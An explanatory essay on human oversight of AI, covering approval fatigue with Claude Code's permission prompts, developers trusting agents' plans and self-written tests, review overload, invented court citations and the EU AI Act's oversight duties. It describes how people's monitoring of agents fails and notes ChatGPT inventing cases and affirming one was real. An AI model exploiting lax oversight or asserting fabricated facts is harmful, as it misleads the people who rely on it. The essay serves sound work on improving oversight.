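The first experiment exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test without knowing fractions. They therefore kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the other group, which lost its weakest members. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before giving anyone the AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that AI makes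 people give up sooner therefore depends mostly on the reading experiment.

Participants may also have skipped problems for reasons other than a loss of persistence. They earned the same whether they were right or wrong, and they had just seen a computer solve such problems immediately, so some may have decided that the fractions weren't worth their time. They might try harder at work, where somebody depends on the answer.

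In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. This looks like the split among the programmers, but here we can check whether the way people used the AI explains it. The 37 people who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had one, although both groups had worked without AI help. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to improve anyone's fractions, so the people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or keener to start with. Some of the difference between asking for hints and asking for answers may have the same origin. The groups had similar scores on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems, so it couldn't distinguish people who were good at fractions from those who were very good.

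Cheating is another possible problem. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% and about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after a warning. For the main trial, they moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help. If some of those assigned to work alone secretly used it, the gap between the groups could look larger than it was.

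The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so they can't measure what happens over months of use. They do show that people who let an assistant solve their practice problems benefit less from the practice. In a longer field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse unaided, according to Liu and colleagues. A version of the assistant that guided students towards the solution partly prevented this. That result is better evidence for guidance than the comparison of the six groups of programmers, because the researchers chose which version each student got.

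### Approving an agent's actions

A programmer who uses an agent may write no code at all. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can read a project's files, change them, run commands and try again when something fails. It originally asked for permission before each command or change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users who tired of the prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. They could also switch off all the prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

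The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an early figure from Anthropic that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97%. Like any agreement rate, these figures don't show whether people approve carelessly.

The blog Hyrax reports a test of whether users notice dangerous commands. Testers saw 1,053 dangerous commands and stopped 143, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A program that classified the same commands as safe or dangerous blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its rate stayed the same throughout. The later commands were therefore probably no harder to recognise, and the testers had become less attentive.

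Even 17% is low, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. People who had barely started still let most of the dangerous commands through. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that an agent would not propose anything harmful. A break could restore a tired user's attention but would not help someone who can't tell what a command does.

Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough idea of what the prompts achieve. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who approves 97% of commands and has a 13.6% chance of rejecting a dangerous one would, on average, stop one dangerous command in about 7,400 prompts and reject about 220 harmless ones. This can still be worthwhile if the dangerous command would have erased a company's database, but she is unlikely to stay attentive through that many prompts.

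Anthropic responded by making the classifier the default for most individual and team subscriptions, though large companies still have to switch it on. It says this "auto mode" matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company published these figures to justify the change, and outsiders have not yet repeated the test. A fair comparison must also count the harmless commands that the classifier blocks, since a program could stop every dangerous command by blocking everything. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the prompts would be the better safeguard only if users were far more careful in real work than in the test.

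People seem to read some requests more carefully than others. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. A plan is a page of ordinary language about what the user wants, and users see one at the start of a task rather than hundreds of requests in the middle. They also know things about the goal that the agent doesn't. Users who reject a plan may often be changing their minds rather than correcting an error, but they are evidently not approving out of habit.

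### Shortcuts in checking an agent's work

A coding agent's plan is useful for checking its work only if the agent followed the plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that several assumed the agent had done so. When reviewing finished work, these developers judged the code to be sound if the plan looked sound.

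Hardly any of the developers watched the agent while it worked. Those who glanced at its log looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer said that correcting an agent that had gone wrong seldom worked, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. Many avoided the need to watch by giving the agent small tasks that they could test separately. This is a sensible way to divide the work, and it makes skipping the log less risky.

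Another shortcut was to take passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A test runs the code on an example and compares the result with the expected one, so it can find only the errors that its author thought of. Suppose a shop accepts returns "within 30 days", counting the thirtieth day. If an agent writes code that refuses returns on day 30, and tests it with returns on days 10 and 40, both tests pass despite the error. When the same agent writes the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

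The developers took these shortcuts because they found an agent's code harder to read than their own, and there was a lot of it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. When an agent fixed one thing, it sometimes changed others, so a careful reviewer had to reread everything after each correction. Others did check thoroughly, including one developer who read and approved every line that would go into a larger system because colleagues would ask him how it worked. Several let the agent work unchecked on prototypes, where an error does little harm.

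Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all of them used agents regularly. The interviews show which shortcuts such developers take, but not how common the shortcuts are or how many errors they let through. Agents have improved since 2025. If a newer agent departs from its plan less often, trusting the plan becomes safer, but developers will have fewer chances to learn that the plan can be wrong.

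### Reviewing twice as much code

In most software companies, a developer submits changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

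The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute an increase of only about 46% to AI, because other things changed at the company too. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

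| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI program reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests accepted into the product (merged) | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests that went through without human review rose more sharply than their percentage, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people were not reviewing less overall. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved twice as many others without commenting.

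When a change causes trouble, developers often cancel it with another pull request, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, although one would expect more defects to reach the product. After merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

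That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the human reviews were unnecessary. The AI reviewers may have caught the defects that people used to catch. Human reviewers may also never have caught many serious defects, in which case the company lost little by having fewer of them. Or defects may have got through that nobody has noticed yet. Developers revert a change only after someone finds something wrong with it, which may be less likely when fewer people read the code. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can stay hidden for years.

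The increase in bug fixes also fits more than one of these explanations. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Developers could have been fixing old bugs they now had time for, or new ones in the AI's code. The researchers could not tell which because they did not have the company's list of reported faults.

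A silent approval isn't necessarily careless either, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say. But reviewers with twice as many changes to review would struggle to spend as much time on each. To measure how well the reviews catch defects, the company could insert known defects into a random sample of pull requests and count how many its human and AI reviewers find. It would have to remove the missed ones before they reached customers.

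The company was also an unusually favourable place to introduce AI, because it set no limit on spending for AI tools and much of its code was recent. In repositories (collections of code) that dated from before 2022, developers' output rose by only about 12%, which could be due to chance. A bank with forty-year-old software might see a smaller increase in output and more harm from a missed error.

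### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse the longer people use agents, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that a user who supervises an agent does less of the work herself, so she loses the skill and the habit of critical thinking that she needs to judge it. They also argue that she receives more information than she can follow, so she approves requests out of habit.

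The evidence is strongest for the claim about habitual approval. The testers who saw dangerous commands stopped fewer of them as the session went on, and the reviewers at He's company did not write more comments when their workload doubled. In both cases, people were acting as overseers and their performance was measured. But the decline in the command test happened within one session and might have reversed after a night's sleep, so it shows that overseeing tires people but not that they get worse at it from month to month.

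Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that skills fade partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result later studies did not replicate. They also cite surveys in which people who use AI a lot report thinking less critically, but these people may have differed before they used AI. Finally, they cite a study in which essay writers showed weaker connections between brain regions when they used a language model. This may only mean that the task was easier, and the study did not test whether the writers became worse at catching errors.

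The experiments on programming and fractions support a narrower claim, that people learn less when AI does the work. This matters for oversight, because the programmers who used AI did worst at finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. But they were learning something new, and an engineer who has used Trio for ten years might supervise an agent for a long time before forgetting how Trio works. Nobody has followed experienced developers for a year or more and tested how many of an agent's errors they find at the start and end.

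Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools won't solve the problem. They say clearer explanations and logs would help, but a tired user won't read them, and a convincing explanation can make her more willing to accept a mistake, as with the developers who trusted an agent's plan. They also reject the claim that agents will become so reliable that they need no oversight, because this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated and laws already require oversight.

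The classifier in Claude Code doesn't fit neatly on either side. It is a better tool, and it takes a decision away from people, but it could also leave them with so few requests that they can think about each one. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require human judgement. The danger Bainbridge described remains, because a user who receives only one request a week may have little idea what the agent has been doing.

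### Court cases that never existed

Reviewing an agent's code can take hours, but professionals also miss some errors that would take a minute to find. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with names, dates and quotations. A lawyer who includes one in a court filing makes a commission error. This is also weak automation bias, since she could have looked the case up in a legal database.

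The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in a federal court in New York in which Roberto Mata said that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers replied with a brief that cited earlier decisions in his favour, several of which did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking them.

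The airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted texts that ChatGPT had also invented. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was. This did not verify the case, because the answer came from the same source as the mistake. A developer who accepts an agent's code because it passes the agent's own tests takes a similar risk, although running the tests provides some new evidence.

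In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper. He punished the lawyers for failing to check the brief and for standing by the cases after the court questioned them.

The publicity did not stop such filings. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions from many countries about invented material. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves and had no legal training. In an English case that year, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor's side cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The High Court warned that lawyers who cite invented cases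 risk contempt proceedings.

A second signature adds little if the person who signs doesn't look anything up. LoDuca and the English solicitor each trusted someone else to have done the checking, and the pairs of students in the flight experiment may have done the same.

We can't work out how often lawyers rely on AI carelessly from the number of known incidents. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI research that a lawyer checked and corrected, and a filing enters the database only after someone has noticed an invented case. Invented cases are also easier to catch than most AI errors because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look for them.

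A court could also have software look up every citation. That would catch invented cases, but a language model can also cite a real case for a ruling it doesn't contain. To catch that, a lawyer has to read and understand the decision, which takes time and the skill she would otherwise have used to find the case herself.

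## The European duty of human oversight and the measures tested to meet it

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies and public bodies to arrange human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems before anyone relies on them. These include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education, credit scoring and criminal justice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the European market are high-risk. The Act does not cover military systems, and it leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws.

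### What the Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act places the duty on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the risks, the setting and how much the system does by itself.

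As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or overrule what it produces;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

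All five parts of the European duty of human oversight concern what the overseer is able to do, and none sets a share of errors that she must catch. An overseer who is able to intervene may still fail to do so. For example, the operator of the test car in Tempe could have taken control at any moment, but she was looking down.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help an investigator reconstruct how carefully people checked its output.

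A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users. According to recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

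The second person may add little, as with the pairs of students in the flight experiment. A false match usually shows two people who look alike, so a pair of faces that fools one reviewer may well fool the other. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to find a target among similar faces that software had picked from a database of passport photographs. Participants made errors more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the software daily did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. The reviewers' skill may therefore matter at least as much as their number.

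### Dates and guidance

These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU's amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows an official harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, so providers had no harmonised standard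 to follow for human oversight.

Guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk but leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft a company can't escape the high-risk rules just by involving a person. But the Act exempts some systems in the listed fields if they pose no significant risk. One example is a system that reviews an assessment a person has already completed, if it is not meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may follow such a system anyway, as some pathologists did when they abandoned correct estimates. The provider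 decides whether the exemption applies, and no authority has to check that decision before the system goes on sale.

### Awareness of bias without a way to measure it

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article names only automation bias, although overseers can also be too reluctant to follow an aid. A provider who fears a fine might therefore encourage users to overrule its system more often than they should. The resulting errors would harm the deployer and the people whose applications a reviewer wrongly rejected.

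The duty is also partly misplaced because it falls on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. Workload, staffing and training can also cause automation bias, and the deployer controls those. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to provide competent, trained overseers should include making them aware of the bias, but the Act does not state this.

It is also unclear what would count as a violation. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet its duty just by displaying a warning about automation bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The flight experiments support this argument, since teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

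A court would need more than one bad decision to prove that an overseer was biased, and it would have to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate the difficulty with a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the highest. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has no fixed percentage that would prove her wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the timing of decisions for signs of inattention. They also want the coming standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

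### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

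Courts have also looked beyond the formal procedure. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human involvement little more than symbolic in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. That December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender has the final say. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

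This approach is harder to evade than a rule about who signs, but staff who usually agree with a score aren't necessarily following it blindly. A court would learn more from cases where the score was wrong.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that provide for such oversight and argues that they give a false sense of security.

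He argues first that when a government permits a faulty algorithm on condition that an official reviews its output, it assumes the official can tell good advice from bad. This applies less to the AI Act than to some other policies, because the Act also sets requirements for accuracy, data and risk management. But oversight is still meant to deal with the remaining risks, which may be the hardest for a person to notice.

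Green then argues that people can't do what the policies expect, since they follow wrong advice, overrule right advice and apply their discretion unequally. Many experiments support this claim, but it is too broad. Allegheny County's call workers and a minority of judges overruled their algorithms with some success, apparently because they had information that the algorithms lacked. A policy still shouldn't assume that everyone can do this, but an agency should test its own reviewers before concluding that they can't.

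Ineffective oversight can be worse than none. Officials can answer critics of an algorithm by pointing to the human reviewer, and so adopt a system they would otherwise have had to defend or abandon. When something goes wrong, they can blame the reviewer. Something similar happened after the Tempe crash, although Uber is a private company. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Blaming her was not unreasonable, but Uber had also supervised her poorly.

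The claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt more bad algorithms is plausible but hard to test. Nobody has compared what the same agencies would have done without such rules, and some might have run the algorithm with no reviewer. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain approval through a democratic public process. This would delay good systems as well as bad ones, which would be harmful if the officials currently making the decisions are less accurate than the algorithm. But requiring evidence makes sense even without requiring public approval.

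### Conditions for effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, is more optimistic in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that organisations can make oversight work. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role.

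The option to override an automated decision was of little use to staff in two public services. A Polish employment service formally allowed its advisers to overrule a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, but the advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume.

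Employees may also have loyalties that conflict with protecting the public, and they are unlikely to correct a biased system when its recommendations suit their own aims. The EDPS describes a study by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one without this feature. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

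Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee effective oversight. The British radiologists missed more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them, even though they could overrule it, could see the whole image and had good reason to want to find the cancers. One therefore has to measure whether overseers catch errors and whether a proposed remedy helps them catch more.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

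Explanations are the most popular remedy, and Article 14 mentions tools for interpreting a system's output. In a 2021 experiment summarised by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose significantly less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple, easily understood explanation. Romeo and Conti similarly concluded in their review of automation bias that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate.

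Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation was easy to verify. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for being right. However, a line drawn through a maze is easy to follow by eye, and few explanations of a loan refusal or a diagnosis are as easy to check.

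Showing users how confident the aid is takes almost no effort. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had people predict, with a model's help, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When shown the model's confidence, participants followed its predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low. The joint accuracy of participants and model did not improve, probably because participants had little knowledge that the model lacked and so could not correct its low-confidence predictions.

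Steyvers and colleagues (2025) worded a language model's explanations to express more doubt when the model was less confident, and people became better at judging which answers were correct. Such wording helps only when the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which it was not in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

### Deciding first and waiting for advice

Other designs make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictured meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. Participants gave the worst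 ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer who chose the design its staff preferred might pick the least effective one.

Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not make them slower overall, so the main drawback was that they rejected good advice.

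Researchers who count only wrong advice can easily miss that people may also overrule more right advice when they decide first. Suppose an aid is 95% accurate, and having people decide before they see its advice raises the share of wrong advice they overrule from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of right advice they overrule from 1% to 3%. In 1,000 decisions, they would catch ten more of the aid's errors and introduce 19 more of their own. This could still be worthwhile in radiology, where a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second look.

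### Training and planted errors

Bahner and colleagues found with their simulated plant that experiencing an aid's failures trains people better than being warned that it can fail. But people who oversee a reliable system seldom see it fail, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

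In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) interrupted the search for rare targets with short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether their answers were right. People then missed fewer rare targets. The practice seems to have made them more willing to report a target rather than better at telling targets from other objects, so it also leads to more false alarms. An organisation that trains its staff this way should measure both missed targets and false alarms.

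Airports train and test baggage screeners at the same time with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons and other forbidden items into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable times. Screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed the item. The EDPS recommends the technique as a way to keep overseers of other automated systems attentive. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes something similar for users of AI advice and explains how a hospital might organise it, but reports no trial.

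Planted errors can show how much reviewers miss, as the dangerous commands did in the test of Claude Code's permission prompts. But staff spend time on cases that aren't real, software must keep the false results from reaching anyone, and, as Bainbridge warned, people who often see artificial errors may think the aid is worse than it is.

### Are people with AI better than either alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference.

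The results behind this average differed widely between tasks. Adding the AI improved the result by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding people made it worse by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one task, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In another, people recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are better than the AI at a task are presumably also better at deciding when to ignore its advice.

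Organisations have most reason to adopt a system when it outperforms their staff, but human review reduced accuracy most in these cases, which is awkward for the AI Act. This doesn't mean organisations should remove the reviewers, because the experiments mostly counted all errors equally, while oversight is often meant to prevent a few very harmful ones. The experiments also used AI systems from before mid-2023, and about 90% of the results came from decision tasks. In the few tasks that involved creating something, such as text, people and AI together did somewhat better than either did alone, though this could be chance.

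Newer results still don't show a reliable benefit. In the 2026 complementarity study, combining people's answers with the model's barely raised accuracy. The Swedish mammography trial had much better results, but it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone, so it can't show whether radiologists using AI did better than the AI would have alone.

### How an organisation can test its oversight

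Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect regulators to choose between checklists and experiments, or combine them. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button and whether staff have been trained. It is cheap, but an organisation could pass without catching a single error. Experiments measure whether errors are caught, but they cost more, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another.

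To measure whether staff make an aid's decisions more accurate, an office needs to re-decide only the cases where they overruled it, because staff who follow the aid don't change its result. Suppose a benefits office uses an aid to decide whether applicants qualify under fixed rules, and its staff overrule the aid in 120 of 10,000 cases. Specialists re-decide those 120 cases without knowing what the aid or the staff concluded, and find that the staff were right in 70 and wrong in 50. The staff therefore corrected 70 errors and introduced 50, which raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. With only 120 overrides, chance could produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time even if the checking made no difference, so the office should collect more cases before relying on the result.

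This doesn't show how many errors the staff missed. To estimate that, the office can take old cases that the aid got wrong, change the names and put them back in the queue with the aid's original answer. Staff should know that this happens, but not when. If they catch 42 of 60 planted errors, they catch about 70% of errors, with a likely range of about 58% to 80%. The 70 real errors they caught would then be about 70% of the total, so they missed about 30.

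| | Cases | Staff overruled the aid | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 60 | 42 | Error-catching rate: 70% |
| Real cases, aid wrong (estimated) | 100 | 70 | 70%, assumed from the planted errors |
| Real cases, aid right (estimated) | 9,900 | 50 | False-override rate: 0.5% |

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the aid's usual mistakes. If they are easier, the estimated catch rate will be too high, so specialists should check by re-deciding a random sample of accepted cases. The planted errors must also stay rare. Sixty of them raise the share of wrong recommendations in this office from 1% to about 1.6%. If the aid were wrong only once in 10,000 cases, the same sixty would make errors about 60 times as common as usual, and Wolfe's results suggest that staff would then seem much better at catching errors than they are.

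Specialists could not agree on the right answer to some decisions, such as whether to release a defendant. For these, the organisation can instead plant a known fault in the data and record whether staff notice it. For example, it could remove a conviction from a closed case that staff review as an exercise. Allegheny County's false zeros were an unplanned test of this kind.

An organisation can use the same two rates to choose between remedies. For instance, it can randomly assign staff to decide before or after seeing the aid's answer, then compare the groups. It should weigh errors by the harm they do, record how long each method takes, and repeat the test after software updates and at regular intervals, in case people's skill or attention declines. If 60 planted errors are divided among 20 employees, each gets only three, far too few to judge individuals. Disciplining people for missing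 one would probably teach them to overrule the aid when in doubt, and applicants whom the aid had correctly approved would lose their benefits.
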